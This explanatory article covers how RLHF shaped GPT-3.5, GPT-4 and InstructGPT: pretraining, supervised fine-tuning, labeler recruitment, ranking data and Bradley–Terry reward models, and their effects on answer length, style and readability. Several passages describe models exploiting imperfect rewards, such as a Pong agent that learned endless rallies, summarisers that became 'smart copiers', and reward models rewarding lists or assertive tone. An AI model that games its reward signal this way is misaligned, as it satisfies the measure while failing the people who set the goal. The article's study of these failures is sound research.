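# Reinforcement learning from human feedback in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4: how it works and what it does to length, style and readability

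## How a text predictor becomes a chat model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare several answers to the same request, and a second model learns to predict which one they would pick. Developers then adjust the language model until it tends to produce answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, used this method to turn systems that only continue a text into systems that respond to a request, the best known of which are GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

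OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 on a GPT-3.5 model and introduced GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 left ChatGPT on 30 April 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4 from ChatGPT*, but developers could still use it through the API, which lets other software send requests to OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page later set 23 October 2026 as the API shutdown date for the main versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Batista (2026), in *Fim de uma era*, reported that GPT-4 went offline that day. ChatGPT now runs on GPT-6 models, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Some later relatives of GPT-4, including two versions of GPT-4o, are scheduled to stay in the API until 14 January 2027. Most people can therefore study how the original GPT-4 writes only from text collected before the shutdown.

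### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token, and a rarer one such as "readability" may take two or three. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*). Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so making an answer more likely means making its tokens more likely.

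Pretraining is the long first phase, in which developers adjust the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, 175 billion of them in GPT-3) so that it gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next in a vast collection of text, much of it from the internet. This produces a base model. Pretraining doesn't specifically teach the model to answer questions, because a question on a web page may be followed by its answer or, as in an exam paper, by more questions.

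*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, includes a prompt in French asking for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more writing assignments, such as one about a child whose imaginary friend lets him travel through time, and none of them mentioned a frog. This is quite a reasonable continuation, since a page with one writing assignment often lists several. InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 after further training on human feedback, began the story, with the frog lost, exhausted and in need of a time machine.

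The example makes the training look slightly more effective than it is. Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompts to illustrate a point, though they did not choose among the outputs, and they warn that such samples understate what GPT-3 can do once a user sets up a question-and-answer pattern. Human judges preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. So part of the gap between a base model and a chat model arises because a bare prompt does not make clear that it is a request. Any comparison of their reading levels has to account for this first, because a list of assignments and a story are different kinds of text.

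The further training takes little compute compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues put GPT-3's pretraining at 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second). Training it to imitate written answers took 4.9, and the reinforcement learning took 60. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's post announcing InstructGPT, infers that a procedure using under 2% of pretraining's compute and data can teach the model little that is new, and mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. If that is right, the base model could already write like a children's book or a legal opinion, and the later training changes which style it uses by default.

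### One prompt through the three stages

In an example from the same OpenAI post, GPT-3 continued the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." with a list of similar requests about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. The stages below produced InstructGPT, but the answers and scores are invented.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate good answers written by labelers, people OpenAI pays for this work. Each answer is called a demonstration. One might read, "Some people flew to the Moon in a rocket. They walked around, picked up rocks and flew home." Training raises the probability of each token in the demonstration, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Pretraining works the same way, but SFT uses a far smaller and more select set of texts. After thousands of demonstrations for all sorts of prompts, the model responds to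 requests instead of extending them, including requests for which no labeler wrote an answer.

One reason to continue training after this stage is that imitation does not distinguish serious errors from trivial ones, as Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. A made-up fact and a harmless choice of synonym both count only as departures from the written answer.

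**Learn a score.** The SFT model generates four answers to the moon prompt. The first is plain and correct, the second is correct but full of phrases like "lunar module descent", the third is charming but has the astronauts meet a rabbit, and the fourth breaks off after five words. A labeler ranks them in that order, best first. From this ranking and many others, a separate reward model learns to give any answer a single number, called the reward. Here the rewards might be 1.5, 0.6, −0.4 and −1.1. The reward model can then score answers that no person has read.

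The optimisation step trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The model is now called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks the next action, which here is the next token. The policy writes an answer and the reward model scores it. If the score is better than usual for that prompt, say 1.9, the training algorithm makes the answer's tokens a little more probable. A low score, say 0.2, makes them a little less probable. This repeats over tens of thousands of prompts. The KL penalty, a deduction for straying too far from the SFT model, discourages the policy from drifting into odd text that the reward model overrates.

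The reward applies to the whole answer. Suppose a labeler ranked an answer first for its short words, but it was also the longest and opened with a cheerful greeting. One ranking isn't enough to tell which of these features the labeler liked. Many rankings can be, but only to the extent that labelers see answers with some of the features and not others. Any feature that regularly appears in preferred answers is likely to become more common, even if nobody wanted it.

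### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

The method began with tasks that people can judge by eye but cannot easily write a scoring rule for. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to give. The researchers asked for comparisons because people were more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. They also ran into an early form of a problem that has persisted since. When they gathered all the judgements at the start instead of throughout training, the program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

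Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language in 2019, using a version of GPT-2. With only 5,000 comparisons, they shifted the model's continuations of book excerpts towards cheerful or vividly descriptive prose, and judges preferred the results to the original model's 86 to 88% of the time. Summaries were harder. After 60,000 comparisons, the models had become "smart copiers" that lifted whole sentences from the source. The labelers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none to penalise copying, which is an easy way to keep a summary accurate.

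In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues returned to summaries with larger models and much closer supervision of the labelers. People preferred the summaries of their smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times that size that had learned only by imitation, the figure was 43%. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues created InstructGPT by extending the same method from a single task to the full range of requests OpenAI's customers typed. Their labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

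### Length, style and reading difficulty

People who study the readability of chatbot text point to this training because it uses readers' reactions. A labeler reads four answers before ranking them, and how well each one reads probably affects the ranking. The 2019 result on cheerful and descriptive prose suggests that fairly few such judgements can change a model's style considerably.

The InstructGPT paper gives two models' answers to the question of what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. GPT-3's answer was confident and absurd, based on the claim that pumpkins are strong magnets, and ran to 30 words in two sentences. InstructGPT's answer ran to 97 words in three sentences. It described the outcome as impossible to predict accurately, listed the factors involved and ended with several possible outcomes, although the pumpkin would very likely explode. Ouyang and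 colleagues had told labelers to reward epistemic humility (admitting what one does not know). They suspect that the hedging arises partly because the reward model learned to favor this, but they did not test the explanation.

Three things changed between those two answers, and discussions of chatbot text often run them together.

- Length is the amount of text, in words or tokens. It roughly tripled.
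- Style is the manner of saying something: wording, tone, hedging, headings, bullet points. A flat assertion gave way to "some of these factors might include".
- Reading difficulty is the effort a given reader needs to understand the text. The average sentence went from 15 words to 32, and most readability scores, which estimate difficulty from surface features like this one, would rate the second answer as harder.

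Length, style and readability can change independently. Deleting the middle sentence of InstructGPT's answer would shorten it by nearly half, but the hedging would remain and the other sentences would still be long. Splitting that middle sentence into five short ones would make the answer easier to read at about the same length. Replacing the opening hedge with "The pumpkin will probably explode" would change the style, with a small effect on length and readability. A shorter answer can also be harder to read. "Astronauts retrieved lunar regolith specimens" is only five words, but a six-year-old wouldn't understand it.

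OpenAI distinguishes between length, style and readability when it describes its own products. In the *Model Release Notes* entry for a May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant, it calls the model "easier to read" and also mentions "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses". OpenAI gives no measurements there and does not explain how it made the change.

In their 2020 summarisation work, Stiennon and colleagues measured some of this separately. Labelers rated each summary on a seven-point scale for coverage of the original post, accuracy, coherence (how easy the summary is to read on its own) and overall quality. Models trained on comparisons beat the imitation-only models on all four, with the largest gain in coverage. They also learned to write longer summaries. Differences in length explained about a third of the advantage that the larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, had over its imitation-only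 counterpart. With length held equal, people still preferred that model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, roughly five points less than without that adjustment. These summaries were only a sentence or two long, with a target of under 48 tokens, and chat answers have far more room to grow.

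## Collecting the human data: written answers and rankings

In RLHF, labelers write demonstrations for SFT and compare outputs for the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues documented both tasks for InstructGPT, including the size of each dataset, the screening tests, the labeling interface and part of the instructions.

### Where the prompts came from

Written answers and rankings both start from a prompt. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers who typed them into the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. These customers were using an early InstructGPT model trained only on demonstrations, and they regularly saw a notice that OpenAI might train on what they typed. OpenAI used no data from customers' finished products. It removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, kept at most about 200 from any one customer and filtered personal information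 out of the training set.

Labelers wrote the first prompts for the early model themselves, because people seldom typed instructions into plain GPT-3. Some prompts were arbitrary tasks, some were based on uses that customers had described when they applied for access, and others combined an instruction with several worked examples, such as tweets marked "Positive" or "Negative". Labeler-written prompts made up most of the SFT data, but not most of the data for the later stages. The last row below is for proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that trains the policy against the reward model.

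| Stage | Training prompts | Written by labelers | From customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 |

The PPO prompts needed no human answers or rankings. When an instruction came with several worked examples, OpenAI made several SFT training items from it, each with a different selection of examples in the prompt. The 12,725 SFT items therefore cover slightly fewer distinct tasks.

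Nearly half of the reward model's prompts (46%) asked for a piece of writing such as a story or an advertisement. Open questions made up 12%, brainstorming 11% and chat 8%. Over 96% of the dataset was in English. About a quarter of the prompts set an explicit constraint, such as a maximum number of paragraphs, and some named a reader, as in the paper's illustrative prompt "Summarize this for a second-grade student". A labeler judging answers to that prompt should favour short words, whatever their own taste. The data can therefore teach a model both to adapt its reading level on request and, separately, to use a default level for the many prompts that don't name a reader. Claims that RLHF made text easier or harder to read are usually about that default level.

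### Who the labelers were

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text, such as sexual, violent or political passages, and ranked several answers to customers' prompts. Researchers checked how often these flags and rankings matched their own. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI looked for roughly 75% agreement on the flags and rankings and an average grade of 6 for the written answers, but made the final choice subjectively. Only the ranking task was about general quality, so the screening selected for judgement about offensive text more than for skill at plain writing.

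Nineteen labelers answered a voluntary survey. Of those who gave a nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and the rest came from seven other countries. About three quarters were under 35 and none were over 64. Seventeen of the nineteen had an undergraduate or master's degree. If the other labelers were similar, InstructGPT's training reflected mostly young graduates' idea of a clear answer, and prose that suits them may be hard for someone with little schooling. The published results do not include first language, which would also affect what a reader finds easy.

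Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this group is narrow. They say InstructGPT is aligned to the preferences of their labelers, of the researchers who wrote the instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room, and of customers whom OpenAI had admitted from a waitlist that began with its own employees. As a check, they hired other labelers who skipped the screening and produced no training data, and these labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original ones did. But the new labelers came through the same two companies, so the check doesn't show much about readers in general.

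### Writing demonstrations

InstructGPT's demonstrations were short, averaging about 43 tokens, or some 30 words. Those for labeler-written prompts averaged 38 tokens, with a median of 18, and those for customers' prompts averaged 88, with a median of 39. Many of the labelers' prompts were tasks with worked examples, where a complete answer may be a single word. This dataset offers little support for the idea that demonstrations taught OpenAI's models to write at length, although ChatGPT later had additional demonstrations.

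During SFT, the training program adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the demonstration. For a prompt x and a demonstration with tokens y₁ to y_T, it is:

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to T

Here p is the probability the model gives to the next token of the demonstration. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.05 adds about 3. Training can therefore lower the loss most where the model gave the labeler's wording a low probability, whether that wording was a fact, a plainer word or an early full stop.

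OpenAI trained the SFT models for 16 epochs, meaning 16 passes through the demonstrations. For the largest model, with eight demonstrations per update, this was about 25,000 updates. After one epoch, the models were already getting worse at predicting demonstrations they had not seen, which developers normally take as a sign to stop. Ouyang and colleagues continued because both the reward model's scores and human ratings kept improving. A likely reason is that a good answer can be worded in many ways, so a model can write better answers while getting worse at predicting one labeler's exact words.

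Two details of this procedure make it harder to attribute differences between an SFT model and an RLHF model to the labelers' rankings. OpenAI chose the final SFT models by their reward model scores, so the rankings had already influenced a baseline that was supposed to reflect only the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning also started from a different model, which had trained on the demonstrations for only two epochs, with 10% pretraining text mixed in.

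*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes SFT as a "behaviorist" approach because it copies good summaries, for example, without defining what makes a summary good. A model can still learn much of the demonstrations' style by copying, including their usual length, tone and layout, and when to stop. RLHF is instead meant to infer the goal behind people's judgements. According to Chaudhari and colleagues, this requires assuming that a single numerical score can express the goal and that a model can learn to approximate that score.

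Imitation works less well for questions that depend on knowledge. OpenAI (2022), in its post launching ChatGPT, points out that the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, while a demonstration reflects what its writer knows. Suppose a labeler correctly writes that a small museum opened in 1931. A model with no information about the museum can't learn from this example why 1931 is right, but it can learn to answer questions about opening dates with a confident year. A labeler who writes "I don't know" about something the model does know would teach it to deny knowledge it has.

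Demonstrations also limit the model to what labelers can write in the time available. Judging is often easier than writing, so a labeler who couldn't explain the moon landing well to a six-year-old may still recognise a good explanation. People preferred summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' RLHF models to human-written ones.

### Ranking the model's answers

To collect comparisons, OpenAI showed a labeler between four and nine answers to the same prompt, most of them from SFT models and some from models that had already been through PPO. The labeler first rated each answer separately, giving it a score from 1 to 7 for overall quality and eleven yes-or-no labels, such as whether it followed the instruction or gave harmful advice. The labeler then ranked all the answers from best to worst. None of the yes-or-no labels concerned length, tone or reading difficulty, so if a labeler ranked an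 answer first because it was easy to read, the labels didn't record that reason. Stiennon and colleagues had at least collected separate ratings for coherence.

Ranking several answers at once is efficient because K answers give K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. If there had been no ties, the reward model's 33,207 training prompts would have produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. But OpenAI encouraged labelers to mark answers of similar quality as tied, and then dropped the ties from training. This affects style, because when two answers are equally correct, the comparison is used only if the labeler prefers one for another reason, such as a friendlier opening.

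Training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and the unscreened group 77.3%. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. Suppose every pair has an answer that labelers generally favour, and each labeler picks it with probability p. Two labelers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.726 when p is about 0.84, so roughly one judgement in six would go against the favoured answer. Real pairs differ in difficulty, and labelers probably agree far more often when one answer breaks off mid-sentence than when both are sound but differ in style.

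The published instructions list "writing in clear language" and "not giving overly long or rambling answers" under helpfulness. These instructions come from the final evaluation of the finished models, where truthfulness and harmlessness usually took priority over helpfulness. During training, OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness first. Clarity may therefore have been part of the most important criterion in training, but OpenAI revised the wording throughout the project, and the excerpt doesn't show whether earlier instructions defined helpfulness the same way. Either way, labelers had to weigh clarity against everything else that makes an answer helpful, including how much it covers.

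### What ChatGPT changed

InstructGPT's data consisted mostly of single requests. For ChatGPT, OpenAI had its labelers, whom it calls AI trainers, write conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. It mixed these with the InstructGPT data, converted into dialogue form. To collect rankings, OpenAI had trainers chat with the model, picked one of the model's messages at random, generated several alternatives, and had trainers rank them. It repeated the cycle of ranking and reinforcement learning several times. The launch post does not give the number of trainers, conversations or rankings.

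Trainers wrote both the users' lines and the assistant's replies in the new conversations, so their habits influenced the questions as well as the answers. They could also see a model's suggestions while writing the replies. A trainer who accepted a suggestion added the model's own phrasing to its training data as an example of a good human answer, and one who only tidied it up kept most of its structure. OpenAI does not report how much suggested text remained. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment on people correcting machine-made labels, found a weak tendency to leave errors in place to save work, and found that attitudes towards AI affected how people treated the labels. Correcting a label is simpler than writing a reply, so a similar effect in ChatGPT's data is plausible but not established.

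In the post, OpenAI mentions one preference its trainers had, for longer answers that look more comprehensive, and says this is partly why ChatGPT is verbose.

### Choosing the judges and the question

A team that collects its own comparisons can use a small, trained staff, as OpenAI did, or a larger crowd. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested what a careful crowd misses. They hired native English speakers with perfect approval ratings on the research platform Prolific. To check attention, they inserted answers that belonged to a different prompt, and the crowdworkers marked these down more than 97% of the time. The researchers then checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. The crowdworkers had overlooked many false statements and many places where an answer misrepresented the text it was based on. Inattention cannot explain much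 of this, since the crowdworkers did so well on the attention check. Finding a false statement takes more work than noticing that an answer refuses a request.

Hosking and colleagues suggest training and rewarding a selected group of annotators. The training may matter more than the money, since *Bias in the Loop* found that bonuses for top performers made no meaningful difference. Trained generalists may not be enough for mathematics and code, where *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build better preference data, found language models more efficient and reliable than its human annotators. Open public voting is cheaper still but gives the least control. *compar:IA* (2026), on the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that some visitors may not read both answers carefully and may choose by length, tone or formatting.

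Another choice is whether to ask labelers for a ranking or a rating. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons worked better than scores for robot clips, but the evidence for text is less clear. In earlier research, annotators agreed most when they saw several outputs together but rated each separately. Hosking and colleagues followed this method but showed only two outputs at a time, because they expected five full answers to tire people. OpenAI's labelers ranked up to nine. Rankings and ratings can also conflict, because people sometimes choose A over B directly but give B the higher rating. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite this classic finding from psychology in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. For example, a labeler might choose a lively answer over a dry one when comparing them, but rate the dry one higher when judging each alone. OpenAI collected both kinds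 of judgement but trained the reward model on the rankings.

To save money, OpenAI collected only one labeler's judgment for most of InstructGPT's comparisons. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives reason to doubt that one is enough. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers and explained their choices. In 200 trials, the experimenters secretly swapped in the rejected answer before asking for the explanation, and participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. One participant chose a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the swapped-in answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, for "specific and accurate information".

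The swap result shows that people forget which answer they picked and can find merits in either, but their original choice could still have reflected a real preference. More worryingly, participants in the same experiment agreed with the existing labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of comparisons, only 56.1% of the time, which is close to chance. Wu also trained reward models on deliberately reversed labels. Depending on the model, between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be reversed to halve the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers. Reversing the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the clearest 30% left it largely intact. A team that can afford second opinions on only some pairs should probably get them on the close ones, which are also where style is most likely to decide the choice.

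Adding annotators won't help if they interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Similarly, one annotator may judge clarity by whether the words are short, and another by whether the explanation is complete. The researchers recommend checks such as repeating an item in a later session, rewording the question and randomising the order of the answers. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. But these were contested value judgements, and the researchers accept that people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Consistency checks would also miss an annotator who always reads "clear" as "complete". Detecting this requires interviews or a comparison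 of how different groups respond to the same items.

Even one rater's standard may drift. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes ways to audit whether changes in a rater's state during the work distort the labels, but it presents such distortion as a possibility to investigate.

### What raters reward without being asked

Hosking and colleagues ran the experiment most relevant to reading difficulty. They gave language models hidden instructions to write cautiously, authoritatively, in short and simple words "as if you were talking to a child", or in complex language with technical terms. The tasks were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of annotators rated overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex each text was.

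Annotators tended to give higher quality scores to answers that were more assertive (a correlation of 0.68) or more complex (0.53), although nobody had asked them to reward either trait. They were also less likely to notice false statements in assertive answers. A reward model trained on such scores could learn to favour both traits, and RLHF would then tend to make text harder to read.

There are several reasons to be careful with the 0.53 figure. Annotators also tended to see simple texts as less assertive, so part of their apparent preference for complexity may be a preference for confidence. The complex answers contained fewer factual errors by the researchers' own count, which is a good reason to prefer them. Telling a model to address a child also changes its tone as well as its vocabulary, and an adult who wants a product description may dislike the childish tone without minding short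 sentences. The hidden instruction to write complex text raised perceived quality only slightly.

The experiment makes a bias towards difficult text plausible, without establishing how large it is or whether plain adult prose would suffer from it.

Rating each quality on its own scale only partly solves the problem. In the attention check, annotators should have marked down an answer to the wrong prompt for relevance but not for factual accuracy, because the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. They marked it down for both. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick overall impression and let it influence their ratings of specific qualities. Ratings for "clarity" would probably also partly reflect that impression.

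How much responsibility people feel also affects which answers they choose. *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024) offered participants two versions of ChatGPT answers, one with true and false statements marked and one without marks. When participants chose quickly, they often picked the more appealing but inaccurate text. When they had to take responsibility for their choice, they split almost evenly. Labeling for hours at a fixed rate may be more like choosing quickly, although OpenAI's close contact with its labelers could have counteracted this.

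None of these tastes is universal. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched seven preference datasets for features that distinguish the winning answers, without deciding in advance what to look for. They trained a small network to find recurring differences between paired answers, had a language model describe each difference in words, and estimated how it related to the win rate with length held constant. Some of their results, in percentage points:

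| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LMArena (public votes) | Headings, lists or bold type | +19 |
| LMArena (public votes) | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking for clarification | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM (conversations about values) | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM (conversations about values) | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
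| Reddit | Definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |

These are correlations, but a reward model can still learn from them, and they differ between datasets. Reddit users favour slang, while PRISM's annotators favour a formal tone. Confident answers do better on Reddit but worse in PRISM, where many of the questions are controversial. *HumT DumT* (2025), a study of human-like language, found that preferred answers were about 4% less human-like than rejected ones and also less warm, except in greetings. Whether RLHF rewards a friendly, confident style therefore depends on the dataset.

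Movva and colleagues also distinguish the preferences people express from those a dataset can measure. If all the answers are equally hard to read, for instance, ranking them can't show whether people prefer plain language. Most of InstructGPT's candidate answers came from SFT models with the same training, so they may have differed less in reading level than answers written deliberately for different readers.

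Many developers now use language models as judges in place of some of the human work, which changes which answers are preferred as well as the cost. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compared human and model preferences on answers to questions about academic life. People generally preferred concise, informal answers, while GPT-5.1 favoured longer and more formal ones. Reward models can also disagree with people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on pairs of answers that differed in a single stylistic bias, and the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations.

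## Training the reward model

When a labeler ranks the plain account of the moon landing above the technical one, the ranking doesn't show how much better it is, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer. OpenAI built InstructGPT's reward model to provide that number. It took a language model and replaced the final layer, which gives every possible next token a probability, with one that outputs a single score for a prompt and an answer. Training adjusts the model so that the differences between its scores predict the labelers' choices.

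### From comparisons to scores

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry introduced in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. It assumes that the probability of a labeler preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

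Suppose the reward model scores two answers 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that the labeler prefers the first is 69%. If the labeler prefers the first, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37 (using natural logarithms). If the labeler prefers the second, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17. To reduce the loss, training widens the gap between the scores in the first case and narrows it in the second, where the push to change the gap is about twice as strong because the model had predicted the other choice.

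For a whole dataset of rankings, Ouyang and colleagues give the loss as:

loss(θ) = −(1 / C(K,2)) × E[ log σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) ) ]

- θ stands for the reward model's parameters, and r_θ(x, y) is its score for answer y to prompt x.
- y_w is the answer the labeler preferred in a pair, and y_l is the other one.
- E is the average over all comparisons in the dataset.
- K is the number of answers the labeler ranked, and C(K,2) = K(K − 1)/2 is the number of pairs they form.

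*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Logistic regression is the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, and it cannot separate the causes of a choice from things that merely correlate with it.

The reward model also gives each response a single score for everyone. If half the labelers prefer plain prose and half prefer technical prose, each version wins 50% of the time and the two get equal rewards, just as they would if no labeler cared about the difference.

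The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward would not change it. OpenAI therefore set the zero point separately, before reinforcement learning, by shifting the rewards so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0. Stiennon and colleagues had done the same with their reference summaries. A reward of 1.2 thus means that an answer scored above the average demonstration. Rewards for different prompts are still hard to compare, because labelers only compared answers to the same prompt. A test of whether a reward model favours plain language should therefore also compare answers to the same prompt.

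### Training on whole rankings

The four invented answers about the moon landing had rewards of 1.5 (plain), 0.6 (technical), −0.4 (with a rabbit) and −1.1 (cut off), and the labeler ranked them in that order. They form six pairs:

| Preferred answer | Other answer | Difference in reward | Predicted chance | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | Technical | 0.9 | 71% | 0.34 |
| Plain | Rabbit | 1.9 | 87% | 0.14 |
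| Plain | Cut off | 2.6 | 93% | 0.07 |
| Technical | Rabbit | 1.0 | 73% | 0.31 |
| Technical | Cut off | 1.7 | 85% | 0.17 |
| Rabbit | Cut off | 0.7 | 67% | 0.40 |

The average loss is 0.24. A model that gave all four answers the same score would have a loss of 0.69 on every pair.

In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight of the 36 pairs. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, a single pass therefore repeated each answer up to eight times, and the reward model overfitted, meaning that it learned peculiarities of the training answers that did not carry over to new ones. OpenAI instead treated all the pairs from a prompt as one batch element. The program scores each of the nine answers once, computes the 36 losses from those scores and uses them together in one update, which also takes far less computing. Dividing the sum of the losses by the number of pairs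 keeps a ranking of nine answers from outweighing a ranking of four. Each batch held 64 prompts, and so up to 2,304 comparisons.

Even with this arrangement, InstructGPT's reward model quickly got worse on new comparisons when it trained on the data more than once. This may not be true of all reward models. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many for *RewardBench 2* and found that a second pass through the data sometimes helped. Eight of their eighteen best models had trained for two passes.

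OpenAI used one reward model with 6 billion parameters for InstructGPT models of every size, including the largest, which had 175 billion. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could predict labelers' choices slightly better, but its training was less stable and reinforcement learning would have needed much more compute. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward model produced equally strong models. OpenAI did not report testing whether a small reward model relies more on style because it is worse at checking facts.

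Ouyang and colleagues tested how far the reward model had learned individual tastes by dividing their labelers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth, and rotating the groups. The reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by the held-out group. That is close to how often two labelers agreed with each other. Most of what the models learned was therefore common to the labelers. But a taste that all the labelers shared, such as a preference for a certain reading level, would not lower accuracy on the held-out group.

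### Why surface features gain weight

The loss falls whenever the reward model uses a feature that helps predict which answer people chose. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* includes counts from 2,500 comparisons in a widely used training collection. When only one of the two answers was in list form, people chose the list 65.5% of the time. If a reward model could use only this feature, it would minimize its loss on those pairs by adding log(0.655/0.345), or 0.64, to the reward for a list. Its average loss on them would drop from 0.693 to 0.644. These figures would be the same whether people like lists or careful answers just happen to contain them.

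A real reward model uses much more information, but it still can't measure everything that labelers care about. It can detect a list more easily than a false date, so if good answers tend to contain lists, a list becomes a proxy for some of the quality that the model can't measure. If the model could measure all of that quality, a list that merely accompanied good answers would add nothing to its predictions, and the list's weight would shrink towards zero. Long words could also become a proxy, if knowledgeable answers tend to contain them.

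*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* derives two ways this happens. In the first, preferred answers have more of the feature on average. In the second, called leakage, the feature rises and falls with the qualities that labelers do care about, and picks up some of their predictive power. The paper analyzes direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and assumes that scores are weighted sums of features. But DPO's loss has the same logistic form as the reward model's, so the argument should largely carry over. Both effects come from the comparisons themselves, so collecting more of the same kind does not remove them.

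Adding ties to the training data can make a reward model rely less on a stylistic feature. If two answers are equally good but only one has the feature, and each counts as the winner half the time, the feature doesn't help predict the winner. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) tested this with emojis in *Selective Tie Learning*. In their training data, the safe answer always won and usually had more emojis, while in their test it usually had fewer. They added ties by pairing a safe answer with a copy that had its emojis removed. With 500 randomly chosen ties, the model still picked the right answer only 59.3% of the time. Choosing the 500 ties on which it had most strongly favoured one version raised this to 68.4%. Some of the ties that OpenAI dropped from InstructGPT's data could have made its reward model rely less on style in the same way.

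Labeling errors can make a reward model more likely to favor surface features such as lists. If labelers always chose the better answer, every pair in which only the worse answer had a list would be strong evidence against giving lists much weight. If roughly one judgment in six is wrong, as the agreement figures for InstructGPT suggest, the reward model can treat some of those pairs as labeling errors. Errors are probably most common when two answers are close in quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates annotators this way, drawing on psychology.

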